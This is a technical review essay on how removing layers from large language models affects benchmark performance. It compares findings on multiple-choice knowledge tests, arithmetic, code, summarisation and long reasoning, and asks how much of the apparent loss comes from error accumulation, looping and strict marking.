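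In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a tuned lens, which learns to translate each layer's format into the final layer's. In Pythia-6.9B, the first half of the model moved the valid options to the top of the ranking, and the second half selected among them. On MMLU, the leading option kept changing during the second half, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. The other models they tested followed similar patterns. This supports the idea of stages, but the choice looks less abrupt than in Shi and colleagues' results.

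Gupta and colleagues also tested the stages without a lens. They took the vector at the answer position while the model was judging whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but at a late layer it answered "positive" or "negative". The change came at about the depth the tuned lens had indicated. This is causal evidence that the model settles on a set of possible answers partway through, but it doesn't show where the model picks the right one.

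### Similar vectors, different answers

Shi and colleagues argue that a collapsed model keeps its high-level internal features but gets stuck at an early stage of forming a decision and never completes it. They compared intact and cut models using centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. With half of Llama-3-8B's layers removed, the cut model's last layer most resembled layer 24 of the intact model when they averaged the vectors over all tokens, but layer 9 when they used only the answer position.

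The first comparison may be weak evidence about the answer, because an average over all tokens mostly reflects the words of the question. Those words could have fairly normal vectors even if nothing useful reached the answer position. The cut also kept the original last three layers, so it isn't surprising that the output resembled a deep layer's.

High similarity to the intact model doesn't guarantee ability either. On HellaSwag, the cut Llama-2-7B closely matched deep layers of the intact model even at the answer position, but it scored at chance. The intact model also did very badly on this test, with a negative margin at every layer, so matching it preserved little ability.

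Cosine similarity has the same weakness. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, show that, for small changes,

1 − cosine ≈ (sideways change)² / (2 × length²)

where the sideways change is the part at right angles to the original vector. A sideways change of one fifth of the vector's length therefore lowers the cosine by only 0.02, yet it could still reverse an answer. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, found that cosine similarity is a poor guide to how much performance a model loses along with a layer.

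He et al. also found that the probabilities of the answer options stayed fairly stable under pruning, which helps explain why question-answering accuracy stays flat at first. But they altered only one layer at a time in an otherwise intact model, so the result can't explain a collapse that comes after many removals.

### One comparison behind a strong correlation

Shi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between the transition layer and the collapse threshold across their combinations of model and test. The later the right answer became the leading answer, the fewer layers the model could lose before its performance collapsed. They don't state how many combinations they used, but a correlation this strong needs at least seven to reach their reported significance (p < 0.001).

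Those points come from only three models, so they aren't independent. The transition is at almost the same layer in both Llamas and much later in Qwen, and two distant clusters can produce a strong correlation. The result is close to a single comparison between Llama and Qwen, which also differ in size, number of layers and training. Differences between tests don't add much independent evidence, because a harder test could both delay the transition and make the model fail sooner. Measuring both quantities in a dozen unrelated models would be far more convincing.

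The noise test has a different problem. Shi and colleagues added random noise to the vectors at different layers, scaling it to the spread of values in each layer. Noise with a variance of 0.02 considerably reduced the margin when added during the silent phase. In the decisive phase, the margin withstood stronger noise, including a variance of 0.1 in Qwen3-4B. They conclude that the silent phase is more fragile. However, noise added early passes through more layers and has more chances to grow, so a model with no distinct phases would probably show a similar difference. A sharp change in sensitivity at the transition would be better evidence of distinct phases.

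The Qwen removals also contradict the strongest version of the claim, that cutting into the silent phase causes immediate collapse. The fourth layer removed from Qwen3-4B was layer 2, deep inside the silent phase, yet Shi and colleagues list the resulting model as not collapsed. The results better fit their weaker claim that a model can lose some early layers as long as it hasn't also lost too many late ones. Their targeted removals around layer 18 of Llama-3-8B do suggest that the layers just before the transition matter more than those just after it.

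The pile-up of answers on one option may be a symptom of the damage. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) removed individual connections from small image classifiers, retraining as they went. Accuracy held until only about 1% of the connections remained, then fell sharply as the predictions crowded into fewer classes, even though these networks had no lettered options to bind. Language models can also collapse without the pile-up, since Su and colleagues' collapsed models did not just repeat one letter.

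### Was the knowledge deleted?

Gromov and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of the knowledge needed for the test, which survives the removal of many layers but disappears at a critical threshold. In Shi and colleagues' account, the model may still have this knowledge but can no longer use it to choose an answer.

Deletion alone doesn't easily explain why the failure is so sudden. If facts about law, chemistry and history were spread over many layers, different subjects should fail at different depths. They would fail together only if the model stored them in the same few layers or retrieved them through the same few. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal argue that the facts aren't stored at the transition, because it came at nearly the same layer on each test. This is reasonable evidence against separate stores for each subject, but a shared retrieval step would produce the same pattern.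 If that step were lost, the facts might survive with no way to reach them, which isn't quite deletion or a failure to decide.

The smooth loss after healing doesn't rule out deletion. Gupta and colleagues found that function words and punctuation become predictable in fairly early layers, and their figures for Wikipedia imply that the thousand most common tokens make up roughly 60% of the text. A shortened model could therefore predict much of a web page with few stored facts, and healing trains it on this kind of text. Its average loss might rise only a little even if most of the knowledge that MMLU tests were gone. This is probably also why healing smooths the loss but not the accuracy.

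An explanation based only on multiple choice does not fit the unhealed models well. Their loss on web text jumped at about the same fraction of layers removed as their test scores fell, and predicting web text rarely involves choosing a letter, so something more general must have broken. Shi and colleagues measured collapses without healing, so the missing decision in their models may be one result of this wider failure.

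An experimenter could try to separate the explanations by healing a model cut just past its collapse threshold, then asking it for the same facts with and without lettered options. If the model could write the right answers but not select them, that would suggest the problem is in choosing an option. If it failed both ways, the facts might be gone, or the model might still store them but be unable to retrieve them. Restoring a few of the missing layers could help show which.

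## Which abilities fail before question answering does?

Gromov and colleagues also tested their shortened versions of Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to an everyday scene. Scores on both tests began to fall as soon as any layers were removed and kept falling as more were taken out, while MMLU scores held until roughly half the layers were gone. They used ordinary web text to choose which block of layers to remove, so for each number of layers removed, the same layers were missing in all three tests.

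Loss on web text usually rises when benchmark scores fall. Here it rose steadily as layers were removed while MMLU scores held, so the researchers suspected that some other ability was suffering. They considered tasks that need complicated computation and tasks in which the model writes at length before it answers. MMLU scores also stayed flat when the model wrote out a chain of thought, so they thought the tasks that need complicated computation were more likely to be affected.

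Scores that start to fall early may still take a long time to reach the bottom. GSM8K and HellaSwag differ greatly in this respect.

### Word problems

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed eight of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing them by cosine similarity. Before any retraining, the model's GSM8K score fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Similar eight-layer cuts do much less harm to MMLU scores. Hinostroza and colleagues measured 44% for Llama-3-8B without any repair, which means the model kept nearly half of its lead over guessing. Su and colleagues measured 67% for Llama-3.1-8B with their linear repair.

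Choosing which layers to remove based on GSM8K performance doesn't prevent the failure. Shrestha and colleagues removed layers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one at a time, always choosing the layer whose removal hurt performance on GSM8K training problems least. After they removed seven of the 28 layers, the model's score had fallen from 89.4% to 2.1%.

Choosing layers more carefully can delay the drop in GSM8K scores. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment of Gromov and colleagues on Llama-3-8B. When they ranked layers by cosine similarity, GSM8K scores again fell early. When they instead ranked layers by how much accuracy the model lost without them, and updated the ranking after every removal, GSM8K scores barely changed after two removals. The finding that any removal harms GSM8K therefore applies to layers chosen by similarity. A model may be able to lose a couple of other layers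 with little effect on GSM8K, but far fewer than it can lose before it fails on MMLU.

### Skipping, reversing and running layers in parallel

In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), Sun, Pickett and colleagues compared removing layers with other ways of disrupting a model. They left the weights of Llama-2-7B unchanged and ran its first and last layers as usual, changing only how a band of middle layers ran. In separate experiments, they skipped the band, reversed its order, shuffled it, or replaced each of its layers with a copy of the model's central layer. They also ran the band in parallel, giving every layer the same input and passing on the average of their outputs.

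They used five tests: GSM8K, HellaSwag, ARC (science questions), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and LAMBADA (predicting a missing word). To make the scores comparable, they rescaled each one so that guessing counted as 0 and the intact model's score as 1.

Most changes to the layers, including skipping them, reversing their order and running them in parallel, lowered scores on GSM8K and ARC more steeply than on other tests. When the layers ran in parallel, performance declined gradually on every test except GSM8K. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did the most damage, more than removing them, so the middle layers are evidently not interchangeable.

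Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on the order of the layers than "semantic" tasks such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The parallel experiment is weak evidence for this because it changes more than the order. If M layers receive the same vector x and the model averages their outputs, the result is

x + (1/M) · Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

so each layer contributes only 1/M of what it would normally add to the residual stream. With ten layers in the band, every contribution shrinks to a tenth. Sun and colleagues found that sending the result through the band several more times improved the scores, and that the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. That is what one would expect if much of the harm came from the shrinking.

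Reversing the band keeps every layer's contribution at full strength, so it is a better test of how layer order matters. But skipping a band, which leaves the remaining layers in their usual order, also hurt GSM8K and ARC most. The simplest reading is that these two tests are sensitive to almost any disturbance.

In one worked example from GSM8K, the problem asked for the total cost of three sets of clothes. With three middle layers running in parallel, the model set up the right multiplications but got them wrong, writing that 42 × 3 is 142. It also added the three products incorrectly, giving a total of 192.50 instead of 263. The correct answer was 243.

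Mistral-7B followed much the same trends as Llama-2-7B. Pythia-6.9B was easier to damage, especially by reordering its layers. Skipping the same proportion of layers had similar effects on the median score across the tests for the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2.

ARC is multiple choice, yet its scores fell along with those on GSM8K, so the results don't split simply into reasoning and question answering. In the twelve-layer cut described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B also lost far more on the easier half of ARC than on MMLU. MMLU may be unusually resistant to layer removal, even for a multiple-choice test.

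### Competition problems and thinking time

Reasoning for thousands of tokens before answering is among the most fragile abilities. Wang and colleagues removed layers from the 36-layer Qwen3-8B in order of Block Influence. MMLU scores declined gently, but the score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, was near zero once 10% of the layers (three or four) were gone.

Wang and colleagues report different effects of removing a single layer under two set-ups. In their introduction, AIME24 performance collapses after one removal, using the default settings of a standard evaluation program and one method of choosing layers. In their main results, Qwen3-8B without one layer largely keeps its ability to do better with more thinking. For those results, they limited how many tokens the model could spend on thinking and compared three methods: Block Influence, removal backwards from the second-to-last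 layer, and LaCo, which merges neighbouring layers instead of deleting them.

Their scores under thinking limits support the milder description. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME24, averaged over the three methods.

| Thinking limit (tokens) | One layer removed | Two layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| 1,024 | 31.9% | 10.7% |
| 2,048 | 35.9% | 10.7% |
| 4,096 | 37.4% | 12.2% |
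| 8,192 | 44.8% | 14.8% |

A model that solves 45% of these problems has not collapsed. The second removal did far more harm. At the highest limit, accuracy fell by 30 percentage points, or nine of the 30 problems.

With so few problems, random variation matters, but Wang and colleagues ran the same settings two more times as baselines for other experiments. At 8,192 tokens, the models without one layer scored 47.8% and 43.3% in those runs, and the models without two scored 14.4% and 17.8%. Repeated runs therefore differ by a few points, much less than the gap between removing one layer and removing two.

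The extra runs also help show that removing a second layer eliminated most of the benefit of longer thinking. Raising the thinking limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added 10 to 13 points in all three sets of runs with one layer removed. With two layers removed, the change ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of four.

Not every hard test shows a large drop in score when one layer is removed. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, Qwen3-8B without one layer scored close to the intact model and sometimes slightly higher. Its score fell sharply after two or three removals, as it did on AIME24. However, guessing earns about a quarter of the marks on GPQA, so a small loss of ability is harder to see.

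The other model they tested, s1.1-7B, was more fragile. It is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with further training on 1,000 worked reasoning problems. Removing one layer considerably reduced the benefit of longer thinking, and with two layers removed, longer thinking sometimes lowered its scores. Its reasoning ability might be less robust because it had so little reasoning training, but comparing two models that differ in several ways can't establish that.

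The damage may also depend on the text used to rank the layers. Wang and colleagues measured Block Influence on books and found that the first layers to remove from Qwen3-8B were 20, 17 and 21. When they used competition mathematics instead, the first three were 2, 3 and 1. The ranking for Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed. Layers that change Qwen's residual stream little on books may change it more on mathematics, so a ranking based on mathematics might allow more layers to be removed before AIME24 scores fall. But the seven-layer cut to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chosen using GSM8K problems themselves, suggests the benefit may be small.

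### Code and summaries

Code generation, like mathematics, can fail early. Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then tested each model on GSM8K (mathematics), HumanEval+ (Python functions) and XSum (news summaries). Removing a single layer could sharply lower the mathematics or code score. Removing some other layers, including early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama, made little difference. Which layers caused damage when removed varied with both the model and the task.

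XSum scores mostly held steady. They fell only where removing a layer damaged the model's writing in general, for example by making it repeat itself. All three tests require the model to write text, so that requirement alone doesn't make a task fragile.

Shrestha and colleagues also removed several layers at once and then fine-tuned the model on answers written by the intact model. This training repairs part of the damage, so the figures below understate the damage from the cuts alone. The figures show the share of its original score that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept when the researchers used Block Influence to choose which layers to remove. MBPP+ is a second programming test.

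| Layers removed (of 32) | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.2% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 75.5% | 55.8% | 96.3% |
| 6 | 81.8% | 65.5% | 53.0% | 78.8% |
| 8 | 75.8% | 63.4% | 39.0% | 75.4% |

Coding scores fell first, and they fell more on MBPP+ than on HumanEval+. Both benchmarks describe in plain language what the program should do, but HumanEval+ also supplies the function's opening lines, which leaves the model less to get right. With eight layers removed, scores fell as much on XSum as on GSM8K, though the two aren't strictly comparable because only XSum gives partial credit.

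Some of the cut models failed at summarisation but could still do mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.1% of its GSM8K score but only 3.7% of its XSum score after two layers were removed from its end and it received the same kind of fine-tuning. Mistral with a quarter of its layers removed never kept more than 11% of its XSum score, regardless of the layer-selection method or fine-tuning data.

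These failures probably have more to do with the form of the output than with the ability to summarise. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the same eight-layer cut of Llama twice on the instruction dataset Alpaca. The model kept 6.2% of its XSum score when trained on the dataset's own answers, and 86.0% when trained on the intact model's answers to the same prompts. It is unlikely to have learned to summarise from scratch from about 50,000 general examples, so the lower score more likely comes from the style or length of what it wrote.

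### HellaSwag

Findings conflict more on HellaSwag than on mathematics or code. Gromov and colleagues found that removing any layers from Llama-2-70B reduced its accuracy. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and saw large losses only near the start of the model, where removing one layer could lower accuracy by 30 percentage points. Removing any one middle or late layer barely changed accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly.

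They found the same pattern on a lookup test, in which the model has to find the value stored under a given key. Removing one of the first few layers lowered the score by as much as 80 points, while removing any later one barely changed it. On this evidence, HellaSwag responds to layer removal much like simple retrieval and very differently from GSM8K.

Hinostroza and colleagues objected to how Gromov and colleagues chose which layers to remove. When they ranked the layers of Llama-3-8B by measured accuracy loss, the model still scored over 75% on HellaSwag with seven of its 32 layers removed, compared with 78.9% when intact. They argue that this undermines the claim that reasoning tasks need every layer. The result shows that some layers are unnecessary for HellaSwag, but these may not be the deep layers that Gromov and colleagues removed.

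The results from single and repeated removals can both be right, because small losses add up. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed eight layers by cosine similarity, Llama-3-8B's HellaSwag score fell from 78.9% to 69.4%, an average of about 1.2 points per layer. A loss that small is hard to see in a chart of single removals, where removing an early layer lowers the score by up to 30 points, but in a curve of accumulated removals it appears as an immediate decline.

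Whether HellaSwag fails before MMLU is a separate matter, and raw scores are a poor guide because guessing earns 25% on both. A fairer measure is the share of the model's lead over guessing that it keeps:

share kept = (score after removal − guessing score) / (intact score − guessing score)

For the HellaSwag example, the formula gives (69.4 − 25) / (78.9 − 25), or 82%. The table applies it to results from Hinostroza and colleagues (the Llama-3-8B rows) and Shrestha and colleagues (the other rows), all for models with about a quarter of their layers removed. GSM8K's guessing score is close to zero.

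| Model | How the layers were chosen | Retraining | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Cosine similarity | None | 48% | 82% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy loss on a mix of eight benchmarks | None | 82% | 90% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Block Influence | Yes | 97% | 70% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Block Influence | Yes | 85% | 74% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Block Influence | Yes | 31% | 73% | 33% |

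HellaSwag scores fall fairly evenly, and models keep 70–90% of their lead over guessing in every row. On MMLU, losses range from almost none of that lead to more than two thirds of it. This fits the sudden drop described earlier, since removing a quarter of the layers may or may not take a model past its MMLU threshold. HellaSwag looks like the more fragile test until a model passes that threshold, after which MMLU does. Llama-2-70B can lose nearly half its layers before reaching the threshold, so Gromov and colleagues could remove many layers and see HellaSwag decline first.

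The Qwen row also shows that mathematics does not always fail before question answering, since MMLU and GSM8K lost about the same share of their scores there. Retraining had probably raised the GSM8K score by then, because models that were not retrained score near zero. The claim that mathematics fails first is best supported for models that lost few layers and were not retrained.

HellaSwag's slow decline may be due entirely to poorer text prediction rather than weaker reasoning. Hinostroza and colleagues scored each ending by its likelihood, adjusted for length. A model can do well on this measure by predicting ordinary sentences well, a skill that gets steadily worse from the first removal onwards. Gromov and colleagues noticed that HellaSwag and GSM8K scores fell in step with prediction on web text.

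The label "reasoning task" is therefore hard to use as an explanation. Gromov and colleagues call HellaSwag a reasoning task, and it failed early in their experiment. Sun and colleagues call it semantic, and it held up fairly well in theirs. Song and colleagues found that most layers hardly affected it, and they discuss it under knowledge tasks. In all three papers the label fits the result, so it can't explain the result unless there is some way to assign it before the experiment.

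Removing a layer can affect two tests of mathematical reasoning very differently. Song and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on MathQA, which has multiple-choice problems, and on GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution. The most damaging removal of a single layer lowered scores by about six points on MathQA and by 60 or more on GSM8K. MathQA scores have less room to fall because guessing earns some marks, but the tenfold gap is too large for differences in subject matter to explain.

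## Is it reasoning that fails, or long answers and strict marking?

Layer removal might make a model slightly worse at everything, with the damage showing most in written mathematics. The gap between MathQA and GSM8K suggests this explanation, which has little to do with reasoning. MathQA and MMLU use likelihood scoring, so the model writes nothing, while on GSM8K one wrong digit in a written solution can lose it the mark.

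### How small errors add up

Suppose a solution has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability r, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance of a correct answer is rⁿ. The table shows how that chance changes if layer removal lowers r from 0.99 to 0.95.

| Steps | Correct at r = 0.99 | Correct at r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
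| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |

A four-point drop in accuracy on a single choice is easy to overlook in a benchmark score, but the same drop at every step of a 30-step solution can lower the accuracy of the final answer by more than fifty points. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025), which removes attention heads from the upper layers, uses this compounding to explain why scores fall further on GSM8K than on TriviaQA, where the answers are short. The two tests also differ in subject, so the comparison can't separate the effect of answer length from the effect of arithmetic.

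The amount of damage this account implies depends on what counts as a step. In the eight-layer cut described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 79.3% to 0.9% on GSM8K. If a solution has eight steps, r must have dropped from about 97% to 56%, which is more than slight damage, since the model now gets nearly half its simple steps wrong. But if a solution has 100 tokens and every one has to be right, r only has to drop from 99.8% to 95.4%. The true drop is probably somewhere in between, because a model can write "in total" instead of "altogether" without harm but usually can't change a digit.

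Steps aren't independent, either. A model can notice a mistake and go back, so long solutions are more likely to be right than the formula implies. Removing layers seems to weaken this protection. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count how often s1.1-7B checked its work on AIME24 problems, leaving out repetitive passages. The intact model did so about 2.2 times per solution, compared with 0.4 to 0.9 times after they removed one layer, depending on how they chose it. Errors can also be systematic. If a model can no longer multiply by two-digit numbers, it fails every problem that needs this but may still solve longer ones that don't.

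Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so an early mistake remains in the input for every later step. He and colleagues compared the outputs of intact Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with those of a version missing the attention parts of eight layers. The outputs were much more alike at the first token than later on. That fits with accumulating errors, but outputs can also diverge because two models word the same correct solution differently. With only four attention parts missing, the model worded its answer to a word problem differently from the intact model and still got the right answer, 72.

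### The same questions, marked three ways

If marking makes the difference, marking the same questions differently should change which layers appear to matter. Song and colleagues tested this by removing one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scoring the models on MMLU in three ways. The first compared the likelihoods of the listed options, and the second measured the probability the model assigned to a continuation, token by token. In the third, the model wrote until it gave a final answer.

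Under both kinds of likelihood scoring, removing the earliest layers caused most of the losses. When the models had to write, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial losses. A large part of the apparent difference between knowledge and reasoning can therefore appear within a single knowledge test.

Song and colleagues infer that multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency need the full depth of the network. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that the middle and deep layers contribute something a model needs for writing an answer but not for ranking four given answers. That could be reasoning in words or keeping to the form that the marking program requires. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a wrong answer from a right one that the program failed to recognise.

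### Knowledge questions with written answers

Results from He and colleagues on Mistral-7B-Instruct suggest that accuracy on factual questions with short written answers holds up less well than accuracy on MMLU. Such questions need almost no reasoning and leave little room for errors to accumulate, so reasoning and length don't seem to be the whole problem. The study removed the attention parts of eight layers in one version of the model and the feed-forward parts of eight layers in another, so neither version lost whole layers.

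| Test | How the model answers | Intact | No attention in eight layers | No feed-forward part in eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Ranks options | 62.1% | 62.0% | 59.1% |
| BoolQ | Ranks options | 85.9% | 86.0% | 78.2% |
| NQ-Open (facts, no source text) | Writes | 27.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | Writes | 16.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| GSM8K | Writes | 48.4% | 36.2% | 0.0% |

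Scores fell together on the two tests that require written answers, NQ-Open for facts and GSM8K for arithmetic. Without the eight attention parts, the model kept 75% of its score on each, while its MMLU score hardly changed. Without the eight feed-forward parts, its NQ-Open and GSM8K scores were both close to zero.

Sample outputs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct help explain the near-zero scores. With eight attention parts removed, the model answered a simple word problem with a jumble of symbols and digits. With eight feed-forward parts removed, it kept repeating "and your". A model in this state can't write a sentence, so its GSM8K score doesn't measure its arithmetic. The same is probably true of many of the near-zero scores researchers have reported for large cuts without retraining.

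He et al. offer two reasons why a model can still rank answers after losing layers when it can no longer write them. The first is that likelihood scoring depends on very few tokens. On their multiple-choice prompts, the option letters usually weren't among the model's most probable tokens, but their order mostly stayed the same after the cut. A model can therefore get credit for ranking B above A, C and D when it would actually have written something else. How probable the letters are must depend on the prompt, since in Su et al.'s experiments they held most of the probability even in models whose MMLU scores had collapsed.

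Their second reason concerns the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. If layer removal changes the logits by Δz, the resulting shift in the probabilities is roughly

KL ≈ Var(Δz) / (2T²)

where KL measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, the variance gives likely tokens more weight, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of tokens more or less random. Take two tokens with a 50% chance each. If one logit rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the chances become 88% and 12%. A small change in the logits can therefore alter the probabilities a great deal.

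But the accumulation of wrong tokens seems a better explanation than amplification by the softmax. The softmax never changes which token is most probable, so a model that always writes its most probable token (a temperature of zero) will write the same thing whether the probabilities are 88% and 12% or 51% and 49%. If amplification were the main trouble, a temperature of zero should protect a damaged model. Wang and colleagues found the reverse on AIME24, where Qwen3-8B with one layer removed solved 36% of the problems at a temperature of zero and 45% at a temperature of one.

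### Right answers that slip to third place

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, compared choosing an answer with writing one in more detail. They removed half of Qwen3-8B's individual weights but kept all its layers, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to layer removal. The model answered 200 questions about short passages in each of nine languages, in three formats: ranking four options, writing an answer with the options shown, and writing an answer without them.

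To compare the formats, they divided each drop by the most that accuracy could have fallen. When the model ranked options, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, a loss of 3.2 of the 65 points between its original score and guessing, or 5%. The drop was 10% when the model saw the options but had to write its answer, and 21% when it wrote without seeing the options. Having to write the answer therefore made the drop look about twice as large, and having to come up with it doubled the drop again.

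Wen and colleagues then looked at questions where the pruned model still ranked the right option first but no longer wrote it. The first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's possible next tokens. They conclude that pruning usually lowers the right answer's rank without erasing the answer. Smaller Qwen3 models were an exception, losing accuracy at least as fast when ranking options as when writing answers.

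Some of these demotions look more like the result of strict marking. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues count the second reply as incorrect and cite it as an answer that pruning demoted but didn't erase, although 1427 is in the 15th century. The marking program searched each reply for the reference answer, so a vaguer reply scored nothing. Showing the model one worked example, written in the expected style, cut the gap between the intact and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. One example can't teach a model the answers to other questions, so much of the apparent loss must have been in how the model expressed its answers.

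### Chains of thought on MMLU

Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B's chain-of-thought MMLU scores stayed flat at first as they removed layers. This seems to be evidence against errors building up over a long answer, which should have lowered accuracy from the first cuts.

The low baseline weakens this result. Writing out a chain of thought had already cut the intact model's score from about 69% to 43%, which reduced its lead over guessing from 44 points to 18. The model may already have been failing the questions most affected by writing out its reasoning before Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. The questions it still got right could have been easy ones, which it could keep answering correctly after losing more layers.

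A chain of thought can also make an answer longer without making each step depend on the one before. Many MMLU questions ask for a fact, so the model can restate the question, mention something relevant and name a letter, and an awkward sentence in the middle need not affect the letter. In a word problem, each line uses the number from the line before, so an error can carry forward. News summaries are more like the MMLU chains, which may be partly why XSum scores hold up. One poor word slightly reduces the overlap with the reference summary and leaves the rest intact.

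So the MMLU result counts against the simplest version of the rival explanation, that any long answer is fragile. It can't rule out that errors accumulate in mathematics, where the steps depend on one another. It also contradicts Song and colleagues less directly than it seems to. They removed each layer in turn, including important ones, from models with 32 and 36 layers, whereas Gromov and colleagues removed the layers that looked least important from a model with 80.

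### Sums with no working

A better test is mathematics that requires no written solution. Shrestha and colleagues gave models 200 problems of the form "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", with single-digit numbers and single-digit answers. They looked only at the first token after "Answer:" and counted a problem as correct if the model gave the right digit the highest probability. The model therefore can't build on earlier mistakes, repeat itself or get the format wrong.

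Accuracy still fell. With a quarter of their layers removed, the three models tested averaged 29%, compared with about 10% for random guessing. The intact Llama model scored about 60%. Fine-tuning the cut models recovered only part of the loss. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Llama, most of the damage came from layers near the middle, which were broadly the same layers whose removal hurt GSM8K scores. The probability of the right digit fell along with accuracy, so the drop doesn't come only from cases where a small change in probability switched the model's answer.

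This is the strongest evidence that layer removal damages arithmetic itself. Accumulating errors can't explain it, and neither can an unusual answer format.

But the test doesn't show that arithmetic is more fragile than knowledge. That would require arithmetic to lose more than MMLU when both are marked on a single token. If the three intact models had averaged 60%, as Llama did, the cut models would have kept (29 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 38%, of their lead over guessing. Llama-3-8B kept 48% of its lead on MMLU when Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of its layers without retraining it. Those figures are fairly close, given that they come from different models. A higher intact average would widen the gap, but a firm comparison would require running both tests on the same cut model.

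The sums are also harder than they look, and even the intact Llama scores only 60%. To answer (7 + 5) − 6 in one token, the model has to work out 12 and subtract 6 without writing anything down. In a GSM8K solution, it could write 12 first and subtract in the next step. The test may therefore exaggerate how often a cut model would get an ordinary written step wrong.

### One wrong product, one wrong bracket

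One of Shrestha and colleagues' cut models chose the right steps for a GSM8K problem but got two multiplications wrong. In the problem, a man buys 4 chickens and later has 8 times as many, each laying 6 eggs a day, and the model must find how many eggs he collects in a week. The model correctly worked out that he had 32 chickens, but then wrote that 32 × 6 = 364, when the product is 192. It multiplied 364 by 7 and got 2,448 instead of 2,548. The correct answer to the problem is 1,344.

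The model set up the right multiplications in the right order, and both errors were in calculating them. Likewise, in the earlier example from Sun and colleagues' parallel-layer experiment, Llama-2-7B set up three products correctly but miscalculated them. "Loss of reasoning" describes these failures poorly, because the part most people would call reasoning survived. Two chosen examples can't show how common such errors are, but Shrestha and colleagues report that they were frequent after removing deeper layers from Qwen or middle layers from Llama.

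Some of the code failures are just as narrow. One task was to find the smallest number of elements to change so that a list reads the same in both directions. The cut model used the right method, comparing each element in the first half with its partner in the second half and counting the mismatches. The only error was a round bracket in place of a square one, in `arr[n - 1 - i)`, which stopped the program from running.

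Removing layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B sharply increased bracket errors. Removing some layers of Mistral made it label its code blocks wrongly, which alone can stop the marking program from running the answer. In such cases the damage is small, but all-or-nothing marking turns it into a complete failure. A human marker would give most of the marks to the palindrome function but few to the answer of 2,448 eggs.

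Strict marking explains less of the drop on the competition problems. Wang and colleagues used a second model to judge the answers, so odd formatting shouldn't have lowered the scores, but AIME24 scores still fell steeply.

### Models that repeat themselves

A model can also fail a long problem by never finishing its answer. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared in it at least ten times. The intact Qwen3-8B looped in 10% of its answers. With one or two layers removed, the share that looped depended on the removal method.

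| Method | One layer removed | Two layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Block Influence | 40% | 100% |
| Backwards from the second-to-last layer | 53% | 87% |
| LaCo (merging layers) | 3% | 10% |

In one example, s1.1-7B with one layer missing had to find the smallest prime whose square divides some number of the form n⁴ + 1. It correctly found 17, then repeatedly stated that 17 divides 83,521 − 17, which is true but doesn't help. The model also made calculation errors on this problem. Wrong steps and looping therefore both contributed to the failure, but the compounding formula describes only the wrong steps.

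Looping prevents a model from solving some problems, but it can't be the whole cause of the decline. The LaCo results are the clearest evidence. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned their cut models very lightly, using the lowest of several learning rates. The model with one layer merged by LaCo then solved 17% of AIME24 problems. The model missing its second-to-last layer solved 57%, even though its looping share before fine-tuning had been 53%, compared with 3% for the LaCo model.

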